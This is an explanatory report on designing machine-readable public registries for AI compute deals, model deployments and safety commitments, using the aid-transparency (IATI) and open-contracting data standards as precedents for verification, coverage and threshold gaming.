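# Designing machine-readable public registries for AI compute and safety commitments

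## What a public registry of AI compute, deployments and safety commitments would record

A public registry holds structured records that organisations file about their activities and that anyone can read. Governments already run registries for companies, medicines, chemicals and nuclear material. In the United States, makers of medical devices enter each product in a federal database under a permanent code, so that regulators can follow the device throughout its life. In the European Union, suppliers register every chemical substance they make or import in quantities above one tonne a year. *AI Model Registries* (McKernon, Glasser and colleagues, 2024) proposed a national database in which developers would register each sufficiently powerful AI model before releasing it, then confirm or correct the entry twice a year. That database would be largely confidential and intended mainly for governments.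 A public registry would also let researchers, journalists and customers check what AI companies buy, release and promise.

### Three kinds of record

A compute record describes a purchase or lease of AI chips, or of the data-centre capacity that houses and powers them. In November 2026 the cloud company TensorWave announced that it would supply OpenAI with 457 megawatts of capacity, which companies usually measure by electrical power, for six years (Dina, 2026, *TensorWave OpenAI deal*). The capacity will run on AMD's MI455X chips, and the first of it should come online in the first half of 2027. TensorWave expects to finish by early 2028. Neither company gave a price or named the sites, so a record of this deal would have at least two gaps on the day of filing. The format would need a way to mark a value as withheld, so that readers could distinguish it from one left out by mistake.

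A deployment record describes making one version of a model available for use, whether to the public, to customers or inside the company. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic's staff used its Mythos model widely during the later stages of its development. A model can therefore have several deployment dates, and the internal one can be well before the others. Researchers disagree about what counts as internal. Most earlier work covers only systems that nobody outside the developer can use. Charnock and colleagues include any model that does privileged work for its developer, such as writing training code or running safety evaluations, even if outsiders can buy access to the same model. Two companies with identical practices would file different numbers of deployments if they used different definitions.

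A commitment record holds one checkable promise from a public pledge or a safety framework, the document in which a developer says which dangers it tests for and what it will do if it finds them. For example, Anthropic has promised to publish a changelog with justifications within thirty days of any material update to its compliance framework (Zhu 2026, *Silent Revision*). This promise is easy to turn into a record because it has an actor, an action, a trigger and a deadline.

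Each kind of record is useful alone, but some questions need all three, such as whether a company deployed a model trained on a given cluster (a group of chips that work together as one machine) before completing the tests it had promised. The compute record identifies the cluster and who controlled it. The deployment record identifies the model version, the cluster that trained it and the date it became available to the public. The commitment record gives the promised tests and the event they must precede. Answering the question also requires the date the company finished testing, which can be compared with the date the model became available.

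### Why PDFs and web pages fall short

Much of the information a registry would need is already public, but it is scattered across many documents. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) sets out an index of AI governance, with a table that gives a source for each indicator. The sources include system cards (the documents that developers publish alongside a model), reports from government safety institutes, national legal databases, lists of signatories, companies' progress reports and code-sharing sites. Someone has to find and read each document, work out whether two of them describe the same model, and repeat the work when the next model comes out. A commenter in *Earned Trust through AI System Assurance* (2024), a report from the US government agency NTIA, called the lack of a standard reporting framework one of the greatest barriers to AI accountability.

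Figures in prose are also hard to compare. In August 2026, OpenAI leased data-centre capacity in Ohio from SB Energy. *OpenAI leases 10-gigawatt AI data center campus from SoftBank's SB Energy* (Deutscher, 2026) put the campus at 10 gigawatts, while Bloomberg's *Nvidia Will Back First Phase of OpenAI Project* (2026) reported up to roughly 8 gigawatts of computing capacity. Both figures may be right, since a campus also needs power for cooling and other equipment. But a program collecting such stories could not determine whether they described one lease measured in two ways or two leases.

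Owners can also change their web pages. Zhu collected every retrievable public version of the safety frameworks of the twelve developers that published one after a 2024 AI safety summit in Seoul. Developers had changed the text of nine files while keeping the same web address or version label, and two of those changes were material. Zhu could not retrieve three other known versions.

Zhu also compared successive versions promise by promise to see whether the developer's own account of each revision disclosed every change. Across the eight revisions that came with such an account, 64% of 392 material changes were not disclosed. The figure falls to 30% if mentioning the general class of promise that changed counts as disclosure. Language models did much of the coding and no second person coded independently, so these rates are less certain than the finding about replaced files, which anyone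 can check against the stored copies.

### The parts of a data standard

A data standard is an agreed set of fields, definitions and formats that lets software read and combine records from different publishers (organisations that file records about their own activities). Governments use one, the Open Contracting Data Standard, to publish their contracts. Its guide for publishers, *Assessing data quality*, illustrates the parts of such a standard.

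Fields are the slots in a record, such as supplier, start date or capacity. Each needs a definition precise enough that two people would fill it in the same way. For the Ohio lease, that probably means separate fields for the site's total power and the power available to computing equipment. For models, McKernon and colleagues proposed fields including the developer, number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), training computation, training data, hardware, security measures and test results.

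An identifier is a permanent code for one organisation, contract, site, model or commitment, written the same way in every record. Publishers of contracting data start all their codes with a registered prefix, so two governments cannot issue the same code. Identifiers can also prevent double counting. The TensorWave deal, for example, falls under an older agreement in which OpenAI and AMD planned for up to 6 gigawatts. Adding the two announcements gives 6.457 gigawatts, which counts TensorWave's share twice. If the TensorWave record included the parent agreement's code, software could exclude the duplicate.

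A codelist is a fixed list of permitted values for a field. The field for a data centre's status might allow only "announced", "contracted", "installed" or "operating". The registry would list TensorWave's 457 megawatts as "contracted", so an analyst adding up the capacity in use today would leave them out.

A validator is software that checks whether a record follows the standard's format. The registry holds the records, or lists where to find them, and has rules on who may or must file. Under the contracting standard, a program must be able to download all of a publisher's data, because clicking through thousands of pages is not much easier for an analyst than working from a stack of PDFs. An open licence gives readers legal permission to copy, merge and republish the data. Version history keeps each earlier version of a record with its date, so the old version stays readable after a correction.

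### Training compute and legal thresholds

The registry would record the total computation used to train a model, because legal duties depend on it. Developers count this total in FLOP, and one FLOP is a single arithmetic operation on numbers. It is easily confused with a chip's speed, which is a rate measured in FLOP per second, because the abbreviations look alike. According to *AI Sovereignty* (2026), a machine that runs for a day at one petaFLOP (10¹⁵ FLOP) per second performs 86,400 petaFLOP.

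A compute threshold is an amount of training computation above which a legal duty applies. Under the EU's AI Act, regulators presume that a general-purpose model has "high impact capabilities" once its cumulative training computation exceeds 10²⁵ FLOP (European Commission, *Article 51*). California's threshold is ten times higher, at 10²⁶ FLOP, and counts later fine-tuning and other modifications along with the original training run, according to a summary by the law firm Orrick, *California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025). Computation is a useful proxy for what a model can do, as the research group Epoch AI argues from its link with benchmark scores, but more models cross any fixed threshold as developers use more computation for training. Bertuzzi (2026) reported in April that the EU could expect tens of models above its threshold within months, and that the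 Commission had not committed to updating the threshold.

Developers can estimate training compute in two ways. The first is to multiply the model's parameters by the number of tokens (fragments of text) in its training data, then multiply the result by about 6. *Hugging Carbon* (2026) gives a range of 5 to 8 for that constant, and the choice can determine whether a model exceeds the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP. A model with 150 billion parameters and 12 trillion training tokens comes to 1.08 × 10²⁵ FLOP with a constant of 6, but 9 × 10²⁴ with a constant of 5.

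The second method works from the hardware:

C = N × L × H × U

Here N is the number of chips, L is the number of seconds they ran, H is their peak speed in FLOP per second, and U is the share of that peak they achieved. *Thomson* (2026), a technical report on a family of language models, includes a full calculation of this kind. The developers calculated 4.6 × 10²³ FLOP for their larger model, far under the EU threshold. They used values of U measured while training a smaller model, which made the total about 2.2 times what it would have been if they had assumed a flat 30%. If a registry recorded training computation without the method used to calculate it, nobody could safely compare the figures.

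### Valid, complete, accurate and on time

Suppose a developer called Example Labs files the record below. The last column gives the truth, which readers of the registry cannot see.

| Field | Value filed | What the validator checks | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | EX-M12 | Code starts with the publisher's prefix | As filed |
| Training cluster | EX-C03 | Code starts with the publisher's prefix | As filed |
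| Training computation | 9.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP | Value is a positive number | 1.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP |
| Promised tests completed | 26 February 2027 | Date is real | 19 March 2027 |
| Deployment type | Public | Value is on the codelist | As filed |
| Deployment date | 1 March 2027 | Date is real | As filed |

The record passes every check, but it does not reveal a model above California's threshold or a broken promise. Format validity means only that a record follows the rules of the standard. A validator cannot check whether the record is accurate because it has no access to the facts the record describes.

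Registry maintainers know that format checks can't show whether an entry is true, though their vocabulary can obscure this. The maintainers of the contracting standard measure what they call correctness by counting structural errors, conformance issues and quality warnings, all of which software can find in the file. These checks would miss a plausible but wrong price in the right format. The Coalition for Health AI, which runs a registry of summary cards for medical AI models, acknowledges this limit. Its director of responsible AI, Merage Ghane, said in Fierce Healthcare's *CHAI creates central repository for AI model cards* that the aim was to make sure "everything is where it's supposed to be" on each card. Hospitals still have to find out how a model would perform in their own setting.

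A record's completeness is the share of its fields that the publisher filled in. A registry's completeness is its coverage, the share of the records it should contain that are actually there. The most advanced publishers of contracting data report coverage both by number and by value, and publishers of compute records would need to do the same. A company that filed forty small leases and left out one gigawatt campus would have disclosed 98% of its leases but perhaps only a small fraction of its capacity.

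Timeliness is the delay between an event and its appearance in the registry. Publishers of contracting data can pass the basic test with a single record from the past four quarters, which would be very slow for AI. McKernon and colleagues' twice-yearly confirmation is quicker. Charnock and colleagues suggest that developers report benchmark scores for internally deployed models at every major update or every 90 days, whichever comes first. If Example Labs had filed a truthful record in 2028, it would have been valid, complete and accurate, but it would not have helped anyone deciding in March 2027 whether to use the model. Aid donors and public buyers have more than a decade of experience with such failures.

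### What an independent audit needs

To check the Example Labs record, an auditor needs a second source. Suppose the data-centre operator has filed its own record of cluster EX-C03, which shows that Example Labs used 20,000 chips, each with a peak speed of 2.25 × 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, for 100 days. At full speed those chips would have performed 3.9 × 10²⁶ FLOP, so the company's figure of 9.4 × 10²⁵ implies that it used only 24% of the peak. The Thomson developers treated 30% as a conservative assumption and used values as high as 85% for one stage of training. Even at 30%, Example Labs would have passed 10²⁶ FLOP. This doesn't prove that the company lied, since some training runs are inefficient, but the auditor can ask why its utilization was so low.

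The check works only because someone else filed the cluster record. If Example Labs had filed both records, it could have adjusted the chip count to make them agree. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), none of the existing compute rules includes an independent technical way to verify reported training computation. In other fields, inspectors provide the second source, as in the US programme that registers laboratories handling dangerous pathogens and toxins. The chip count would not reveal the false test date. To catch that, the auditor would need a dated record from an outside tester or access to the company's own logs.

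Measuring a registry's coverage requires a known population, because forty listed models might be all of them or a tenth. The contracting standard's maintainers ask each publisher to include every case in a stated population, such as all contracts above a threshold since 2020 except those of state-owned enterprises. An AI developer could likewise state that it has listed every model it has sold access to since January 2026, and an outsider could check that against its price lists. Internal deployments are much harder to check because outsiders have no list of them. If the population is defined by a threshold, coverage can be 100% even while developers keep training runs just below it, because those models aren't counted. Public buyers have the same incentive to keep contracts below a threshold.

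The auditor also needs a history that the publisher cannot silently rewrite. Zhu stored each framework file with a hash, a short code computed from the contents that changes if anyone alters even one character. Anthropic's changelog promise, the example commitment record above, shows why the old texts matter too. The changelog in its compliance framework describes four versions between December 2025 and July 2026, but Anthropic has withdrawn the three earlier texts from its portal. Readers can see the changes the company reports but cannot verify them. An outside archive that had kept the three files and their hashes would have let readers check the changes.

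## The International Aid Transparency Initiative and the index that scores it

The International Aid Transparency Initiative (IATI), a data standard and public registry for foreign aid, began in 2008. Weaver (2018) recalls in *Does the Aid Transparency Index work?* that before then, anyone who wanted to know how much aid was going to Kenya had to work through OECD spreadsheets and would find only aggregate figures. A few donors sold project documents on paper. In 2010 an official in Malawi's finance ministry told Weaver that the government didn't really know where the aid in the country was.

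IATI is a useful precedent for an AI registry because its publishers are varied. Government ministries, development banks, UN agencies and charities all file records about their own work in the same format, and many do so without a law requiring it. Since 2012, Publish What You Fund, a small London nonprofit, has publicly scored the largest publishers, so researchers can compare how publishers behave with and without outside scrutiny.

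### How the records fit together

An IATI publisher produces two kinds of file in XML, a text format that labels each value so that software can read it. The organisation file gives the publisher's total budget for the coming years, its budget for each recipient country, and links to documents such as its annual report. The activity file has a record for each project, with its dates, location, budget, payments and results. Codelists keep the values uniform. For example, status 2 means that a project is under way, and code B01 means that a document is an annual report. A well-kept record can be detailed. The African Development Bank linked 29 documents to its record of one sanitation programme in Zambia, according to Devex's *The world's donors are more transparent than before, new index shows*.

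The IATI Registry stores only links to these files, which publishers keep on their own websites, as Publish What You Fund's *2026 Aid Transparency Index Technical Paper* explains. Software follows the links and collects the data. This arrangement is cheap, and it leaves each publisher responsible for its own corrections. But a publisher can overwrite a file, and the earlier version is then lost unless somebody else has copied it. Zhu found the same weakness in AI companies' safety frameworks.

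The standard also has no way to mark a value as withheld, which a record of the TensorWave deal would need to do. A publisher can state a general policy on what it leaves out, but it cannot mark an exemption on a specific project, so a donor that hides a local partner's name for safety reasons can only leave the field empty.

### Following money along a delivery chain

Aid often passes through several organisations before anyone spends it. Traceability is the ability to follow it from one organisation's records into another's, and without it the totals go wrong. Suppose a government gives $10 million to a UN agency, which spends $2 million itself and passes the rest to a charity that digs wells. All three publish:

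| Publisher | Type of payment | Amount | Paid to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government | Disbursement | $10 million | UN agency |
| UN agency | Expenditure | $2 million | Its own staff and suppliers |
| UN agency | Disbursement | $8 million | Charity |
| Charity | Expenditure | $8 million | Well-drilling firms |

Every row is correct, but the column adds up to $28 million when there was only $10 million. IATI addresses this by having both organisations in a transfer identify each other. The paying organisation gives the receiver's identifier and, ideally, the code of the receiver's own project. The receiving organisation records the money as incoming and gives the provider's identifier and project code. Software can then recognise the two disbursements as transfers between publishers and exclude them, which leaves the correct total of $10 million.

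If the charity doesn't publish, dropping both transfers leaves only the UN agency's $2 million. The software therefore has to drop a transfer only when it finds a matching record from the other organization, which works only if both have used the same codes. The same problem arises when a manufacturer, a cloud company and an AI developer each report the same chips.

### Growth in publishers and projects

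At the end of 2020, 1,241 organisations had published data on 1,028,237 activities, according to Publish What You Fund's *The Aid Transparency Index; Salvaging the $50m global aid dataset* (2022). Five years later there were 1,754 organisations but still "almost one million" activities, according to IATI's (2026) announcement of its annual report for 2025. The number of publishers had grown by 41%, while the number of activities had not grown. The new publishers were probably small, since a charity with three activities adds as much to the publisher count as the World Bank does.

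Only 53 of these organisations update their data at least monthly, and they publish just over half of all activities. The 50 largest aid agencies accounted for 92% of the spending published through IATI, or $237 billion in 2023, according to Devex's *The 2026 Aid Transparency Index is canceled. Here's what it means*, an opinion article by the head of Publish What You Fund.

So the number of publishers is a poor measure of coverage. The 92% doesn't measure coverage either, because its denominator leaves out spending that the same agencies, or others, never published in IATI. IATI's 2025 total of $245 billion in disbursements and expenditure also leaves out unpublished spending, and it counts the same money more than once if any transfers between publishers remain in it.

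### Broken links, mismatched names and refreshed dates

The *State of the Data Review 2025*, published in February by IATI's secretariat (IATI, 2026), examined the quality of IATI data. Publishers had supplied 441,986 different links to documents, mostly PDFs, and the secretariat's analysis tool could open only 57% of them. Websites blocked the tool from almost a quarter of the documents, which a person with a browser might well have reached, and roughly a fifth failed for other reasons. If a registry relies on software for checking, a document that blocks software is nearly as bad as a missing one. The secretariat has discussed a central store of copies, but in February it was still "no more than an idea".

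Organisations' names and codes were the next difficulty. The secretariat mapped about 17,000 organisations that appear in the data as funders, intermediaries or recipients. That is roughly ten times the number of publishers, so most of these organisations appear only in other organisations' records. When two publishers use different codes for the same charity, software treats it as two charities and cannot trace funding through it. The secretariat now produces a daily reference list that pairs each valid identifier with a checked or most commonly used name. Publishers can look up their own errors in the analysis. One found 243 places where it had given an organisation's code without its name, and fixed them within a week. But the secretariat depends on publishers to come forward, and says it has not had the capacity to follow up errors systematically.

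The most instructive problem is with dates. Each activity record has a field for the date when the publisher last updated it. Many organisations appear to refresh this date on every record whenever they publish, even if the record has not changed. A donor that regenerates its whole file each month would give this month's date to a project that no one has looked at since 2023, and the record would look new and pass a validator. This can happen without any intent to deceive if the export program stamps the current date on every record.

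A registry could avoid this by setting the date itself. It would store a hash of each record, excluding the date field, and update the date only when the hash changed. The date would then show when the text last changed, but not when anyone last checked it, so the registry would need a separate field for when an unchanged record was last confirmed as correct.

### How the index turns data into a score

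Publish What You Fund's Aid Transparency Index gives each organisation a mark out of 100. It has 35 indicators in five groups: planning and commitments (15% of the total), finance and budgets (25%), project attributes (20%), links to other data (20%) and performance (20%). According to the technical paper, most of the marks depend on both what an organisation publishes and the format it uses. For an ordinary project field such as the budget, information in a PDF earns 16.67 points out of 100, a web page 33.33 and a spreadsheet 50, and only IATI data can earn more than 50.

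For IATI data, software tests every current project and calculates the score for an indicator as

S = 33.33 + (p ÷ 1.5) × t

where p is the percentage of projects that pass and t is a multiplier for timeliness. The multiplier is 1 for an organisation that publishes monthly with a delay of a month, and falls to 0.625 for the slowest. An organisation with 80% of its projects passing would get 86.67 if it published monthly and 82.67 if it published quarterly.

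The formula gives donors a lot of credit for a few passing projects. A donor with one passing project in a thousand would get about 33.4 points, twice what it would get for publishing the same information about all thousand in PDFs. That made sense for persuading agencies to start using the standard, but an index for AI companies that copied the formula would reward a company for publishing a token record.

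Software can't verify that a file labelled as an evaluation is one, so researchers check 12 of the indicators by hand. They draw 12 random items for each, and at least six must be acceptable. If fewer pass, the organisation loses all its IATI points for that indicator. The technical paper acknowledges that the margin of error is wide. By a simple calculation, if 40% of an organisation's documents are acceptable, it would pass about one time in three, and if 60% are, it would fail about one time in six. This sampling error affects the overall score, which combines 35 indicators, less than the result for any one indicator.

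Researchers collect the data twice. After the first round, they send each participating organisation its provisional results, and it has about three months to improve before the final round. Independent reviewers can dispute findings and submit evidence that the researchers missed. The 2020 assessment of 47 agencies involved seven staff, 34 reviewers and more than 20,000 documents.

Even so, a high score doesn't establish that an organisation's data is true or complete. The tests and samples show whether information is present, current and of the right kind, but nobody compares the payments with bank records. Publish What You Fund considered scoring each organisation's coverage, but dropped the idea because the people it consulted agreed that a common method would be very difficult. Instead it compares the data with OECD figures, asks about apparent gaps, and can flag an organisation or exclude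 it. An agency that published half its projects perfectly could therefore score very well unless someone noticed that the other half were missing.

The index also gives little weight to traceability. Identifiers for the organisations taking part in a project are worth only 2 points in 100, and a name is enough for the receiver of each payment. Publish What You Fund reported in 2022 that the use of organisation codes had increased after it began testing for them, so even a small reward seems to have had some effect.

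### Whether the index changes what donors publish

The best independent evidence comes from Honig and Weaver's *A Race to the Top?* (2019). They assembled data on donors' transparency from 2006 to 2013 and compared each donor's performance before and after its inclusion in the index. They also interviewed officials and others in the aid world to find out why donors had changed. In the published abstract, they report more than 150 interviews with key informants between 2010 and 2017, while in her own summary Weaver reports 465 interviews with aid stakeholders in seven countries.

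They found that the index influenced donors, mainly through senior officials. These officials cared about their standing among other aid agencies and did not expect a better score to bring in money. They also learned what good data looked like from repeated contact with the people scoring them. Politicians who wanted more openness could also use the scores to press an agency, though Weaver describes this as a secondary effect.

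Agencies whose main job was aid, such as the US Agency for International Development (USAID), responded to the index much more than bodies that gave aid on the side, such as the US Department of Defense. This is a reason to doubt that a ranking alone would discipline AI companies. A company that sells models does not exist to disclose information, and its position may be closer to the Defense Department's than to USAID's. But researchers at AI companies care what their peers think of them, and nobody has run an equivalent study of AI companies.

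Comparing donors before and after inclusion also can't isolate the index's effect, because large donors were under pressure to become more transparent for other reasons, and some would have improved anyway. The interviews help because officials could say what had influenced them. But the numerical data ends in 2013, soon after the index began, when most donors were still deciding whether to publish at all, so it can't show whether they kept up the quality of what they published.

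Publish What You Fund normally makes its first check for each edition of the index about 18 months after the previous one. Its 2022 paper found that the average score at that check was lower than the final score from the previous edition, and that it rose again during the roughly six months of assessment. Almost none of the 47 agencies improved between editions. Some of the largest falls were in the information that users valued most, including project locations, objectives, evaluations and budgets.

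The decline between editions had mundane causes. Some agencies barely updated their data because departments couldn't get the resources without an assessment to point to. In others, the person responsible changed jobs, and the successor had no reason to take an interest until the next index approached. Automated tools, including IATI's validator and its public dashboard of data quality, were available all year. Publish What You Fund thought they slowed the decline but didn't stop it, because publishers had to choose to look at them and then act.

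Part of the curve in the paper is an estimate. Many agencies tidy their data just before the first check, so the producer assumed that quality had been even lower in the months before and drew this as a dotted line. The depth of the trough depends on this assumption, but the two measured points don't. The producer also used the paper to appeal for funds, describing its unsuccessful attempts to get about $300,000 a year from IATI and arguing that the dataset would deteriorate without the index. A month after the paper's release, Devex's *Aid Transparency Index finds a worrying U-turn* reported the producer's warning that the index might close.

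The fall in scores may also have a less dramatic explanation. The index counts only current information, so an agency that publishes nothing new loses marks as its strategies expire and its annual reports go out of date. Scores rise during an assessment partly because the data improves and partly because agencies focus on what the index measures, having just received a list of their failings from the people who will score them again. Neither point makes voluntary publishing adequate, because users also need current figures between assessments. One such user is Sierra Leone's finance ministry, which used IATI data to look for funding gaps after changes in international aid.

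The British case fits the pattern over a longer period. Publish What You Fund reported that the Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office (FCDO) scored 13.5 points lower in 2022 than the aid department it replaced had scored in 2020. By 2024 the FCDO's score had recovered to 82.9, in the top category. In 2026 it fell again, by almost the same amount as in 2022.

To discourage the cycle, Publish What You Fund changed its timeliness test for the 2026 edition. The test now measures how often an organisation published over the previous 24 months instead of 12, so an organisation that publishes nothing for a year loses marks. But Publish What You Fund still tests the content of the records at the end of the assessment, so an agency could publish a poor file every month, fix it shortly before the final collection, and lose few marks. Checks on unannounced dates would deal with this better. Software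 could run them on every publisher, although sampling by hand would remain expensive.

### The 2025 cancellation and the paid relaunch

On 5 March 2025 Publish What You Fund cancelled the 2026 Aid Transparency Index because it had failed to find $300,000. Forster and Tilley (2025) explained the decision in *Global aid dataset at risk with cancellation of 2026 Aid Transparency Index* and warned of an "unchecked decline" in the data. The cancellation followed the highest scores ever, in 2024. At least 17 aid agencies ran websites on IATI data, and 14 recipient governments used it systematically for decisions. If Publish What You Fund was right, the quality of that data depended on the index, which none of these users paid for in full.

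In 2021 IATI's board declined to fund the index, partly on the grounds that its value lay in its independence. Publish What You Fund replied that it already took money from the British government and the EU, whose agencies it scored. The board evidently changed its position, because *2024 Aid Transparency Index* (Tilley and Jenkins, 2024) acknowledges IATI's financial support for that edition.

The index returned in late 2025 as a service that the assessed organisations pay for. Devex's *How the Aid Transparency Index rose from the dead* also reported this reversal. Publish What You Fund's *Aid Transparency Index 2026 Accreditation Process* sets the price at £17,000 per agency per year, with a two-year commitment. In return, the agency gets feedback, training and, if it scores at least "fair", a seal it can display.

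An organisation taking part for the first time could also choose, after receiving its final scores, to stay unranked. The report would then list it as a participant and give a descriptive summary, but only the organisation would see its scores. Publish What You Fund offered each newcomer this option once, so that organisations could start publishing without public pressure. The option may well have attracted some that would otherwise have stayed away. But it also lets organisations publish good scores and withhold bad ones, which makes the average score of ranked newcomers too high. An AI company given the same choice over an audit of its safety commitments would have an incentive to withhold a bad result. Asking companies to choose before they see their scores would keep most of the benefit for nervous newcomers and remove most of the bias.

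Publish What You Fund charges the agencies it assesses, which creates a conflict of interest, but it took some sensible precautions. The staff who score agencies take no part in discussions about money, every agency signs the same terms, and outside reviewers settle disagreements. It does not sell agencies technical help with their data. According to its *Aid Transparency Index verification and review process*, it would also score and rank all the major government donors from the 2024 edition by the same method, whether or not they had signed up and paid.

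Agencies that did not pay did not receive the feedback. In the previous two editions, agencies had gained an average of 6 points between the provisional and final scores. Publish What You Fund warned before the results came out that donors outside the scheme might fall because they lacked the feedback.

### The 2026 results

The index ranked 33 organisations in November 2026, down from 50 two years earlier. *Donors promise new partnerships; their data says otherwise* (Forster, 2026) reports that twenty scored "good" or "very good". International bodies took the top five places. The African Development Bank came first with 98.8 for its public-sector work, according to *African Development Bank's Sovereign Portfolio Tops World Transparency Ranking* (allAfrica, 2026), an article the bank supplied. The Inter-American Development Bank and the World Bank's fund for poor countries shared second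 place with 97.1. The proportion of good scores is not comparable with that in earlier editions, because organisations that expected to do well had more reason to pay.

The government donors are easier to compare, since they could not opt out. Germany, the United States and the United Kingdom provided over 40% of official aid in 2025, and scores fell for all three. Germany's development ministry and its main aid agency, which the index treats as one (BMZ-GIZ), fell from 75.2 to 59.7. The UK's FCDO fell from 82.9 to 69.0. The US State Department fell from 48.6 to 42.6, but this understates the American decline, because it is now the only US agency in the index and USAID had scored 66.1 in 2024.

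One edition's results are not enough to separate a real loss of information from the other possible causes of these falls. The verification document does not name the donors that opted out of the paid scheme. If the State Department was one of them, the lack of feedback could account for its whole 6-point fall. It is unlikely to explain more than half of the German or British fall, at least on the average figure. The wider window for timeliness may also have cost some donors marks. For several months in 2025, every agency had reason to believe that no assessment was coming, just as aid budgets were shrinking fast.

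Much of the loss seems real, because Forster identifies specific information that is missing. The gaps are mostly in strategies, objectives and budgets for future years, while reporting on past spending has deteriorated less. The FCDO does not publish comprehensive forward budgets for the countries where it works. Germany has cut back on financial and forward-looking data. Researchers found no annual report, budget breakdown or aid allocation policy for the State Department.

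IATI's own totals also include less information about future spending than past spending. By the end of 2025, publishers had reported $245 billion in payments for that year and $115 billion in budgets for 2026. Some of the difference comes from budgets that donors had not yet settled, and some of the payments may be duplicates. But a finance ministry needs the budget figures to plan next year's clinics.

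Spain's aid agency, AECID, by contrast, gained 57.7 points in two years, the largest rise in the history of the index. It can't have started above 42.3. Spain and Germany had the same format, tools and guidance, so the technical work of publishing good data isn't what holds donors back, at least not rich ones. Forster attributes the difference to whether the people in charge thought publishing good data mattered.

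IATI's record is encouraging for a voluntary AI registry, but it is also a reason not to depend on one. A willing company could probably produce good records within a year or two, and an embarrassed one might follow. But IATI's largest donors joined, reached high scores and then let them fall, and the only penalty was a lower place in a ranking that had nearly disappeared. Publishers kept reporting the data that their payment systems produce anyway, but dropped the fields that require a decision to fill in or that someone could later hold against them.

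In an AI registry, those fields would be planned data-centre capacity, the dates of promised tests, and the conditions under which a company says it would stop a deployment. Companies will object that plans change. Forster's answer to donors is that publishing a plan only commits them to state their current intentions and update the plan when those change. A record format can support this by dating each plan and keeping the earlier versions, so a company that postpones a data centre by a year can enter the new date without appearing to have broken its word.

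## The Open Contracting Data Standard and contracts kept below thresholds

Governments use the Open Contracting Data Standard (OCDS) to publish what they buy, from the first call for bids to the last payment. It requires publishers to record every change to a plan in a new file and never overwrite an existing one. The Open Contracting Partnership (OCP), the nonprofit that maintains the standard, opened in 2015.

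Public contracts are also a well-studied case of publishers adjusting a number to avoid a rule. Buyers usually have to hold a more open competition for contracts above a certain value, and they often estimate a contract's value themselves. In several countries, economists have found far more contracts just below these thresholds than they would expect.

### One code and a series of dated files

A contracting process covers everything a buyer does to carry out one or more contracts. The Open Contracting Partnership's *How does the OCDS work?* divides it into four stages: tender (the buyer invites bids), award (it picks a winner), contract (the two sides sign) and implementation (the supplier does the work and gets paid). Publishers can also file the plans and budget that precede the tender. Every file about the process has the same Open Contracting ID, or OCID, which combines the publisher's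 registered prefix with the publisher's own reference number for the process.

Each time something changes, the publisher issues a release, a dated file with the OCID and the new information. A second kind of file, the record, lists all the releases for one process and can include two summaries, as the Open Contracting Partnership's *How is OCDS data published?* explains. The compiled release gives the latest value of each field, and the versioned release gives every value each field has had, with dates.

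The Open Contracting Partnership's *Merging* illustrates this with a small software purchase. The table below follows that example from the tender to the awards. The first row and the last two are hypothetical additions that cover the other stages.

| Date | Release | New information |
|---|---|---|
| 10 December | Planning | Budget of $1,000 |
| 1 January | Tender | Estimated value of $1,000, bids due by 15 February |
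| 31 January | Tender update | Longer description |
| 5 February | Tender amendment | Estimated value of $2,000, bids due by 20 February |
| 1 March | Award | $750 to Company A |
| 3 March | Award | $750 to Company B |
| 20 March | Contract | Two signed contracts, each with the code of its award |
| 30 June | Implementation | Payments of $750 to Company A and $900 to Company B |

After the awards, the compiled release gives an estimate of $2,000 and awards of $1,500, so the agency seems to have saved 25%. The versioned release also includes the first estimate of $1,000, which the awards exceeded by 50%. The agency said it raised the estimate because of feedback from potential bidders. That may be a good reason, but a reader who saw only the latest values wouldn't know to ask why the estimate rose.

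The OCID also lets software avoid double counting by grouping notices about the same purchase before adding up their values. Adding the two tender values to the two awards would give $4,500 for a purchase worth $1,500. The Open Contracting Partnership's *Tips for analyzing OCDS, sanctioned companies, questionable tech contracts* warns analysts about double counting in the British data, where several notices can describe one contract.

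A release needs to contain only what is new, so if a later release leaves out a field, the old value stays. To remove a value, a publisher must set the field to "null", according to the Open Contracting Partnership's *Release Reference*. Publishers should leave out any field that never had a value. A blank in the core standard is therefore as ambiguous as a blank in IATI.

The file format can't enforce the rule that publishers must not overwrite releases. OCP encourages governments to give every release its own permanent web address, but a government could still replace the file at that address, so readers need copies held by someone else.

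### Valid files with little in them

The Open Contracting Partnership (OCP) originally sorted publications into basic, intermediate and advanced levels according to the fields they contained. OCP meant these as steps for governments that couldn't publish everything at once, but publishers began asking it to rate their data against the levels. OCP's *Data quality and quantity* acknowledges that the ratings could encourage governments to fill in whatever fields would get them to the next level, even if the contents were meaningless or nobody had a use for them. As Jiri Skuhrovec of the data company Datlab put it, "Data can be OCDS valid without containing any information relevant to the contract."

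OCP's own software example shows how easily this can happen. Its explanation mentions Company A and Company B, but the award entries in the sample files have no supplier field, so a program reading them could extract the prices but not the winners' names.

OCP has since replaced the levels with eight basic criteria, and it doesn't count a government as a publisher unless its data meets all of them. Four are described above: a registered prefix, data that software can download in full, a release within the past four quarters, and a stated population of contracts with none missing. OCP's review software must also be able to process the data, and people must be able to find the data through a website that search engines index. Publishers must not add their own fields for things the standard already covers. The data must also show who bought what from whom, for how much, when and how.

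That last criterion addresses Skuhrovec's complaint only weakly, because the data has to do this for "at least one contracting process". A government could list a million contracts and pass with complete data for one. The Open Contracting Data Standard guide addresses the rest of the complaint through measures of improvement, such as the average number of fields per contract, and through advanced criteria that few governments would meet at first. One of these requires details that governments tend not to disclose, including plans, losing bids and payments.

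To measure quality at scale, OCP and Datlab built a program called Pelican. The Open Contracting Partnership's *Meet Pelican, our new tool for assessing the quality of open contracting* describes more than 100 checks at four levels:

- Checks on a single field find missing values and impossible ones, such as the year 20019.
- Checks on a single contracting process compare its fields with each other. An award that precedes the bids fails, as does a contract worth less than the payments made under it. In the table above, the $900 payment to Company B would fail.
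- Checks on a whole collection look for suspicious patterns. If every contract in a country used open bidding, the government has probably left out the others or mislabelled them. If 10% of contracts have a value of $0, something probably went wrong when it converted the data.
- Checks over time compare new downloads with old ones to see whether any contracts, or stages of contracts, have disappeared.

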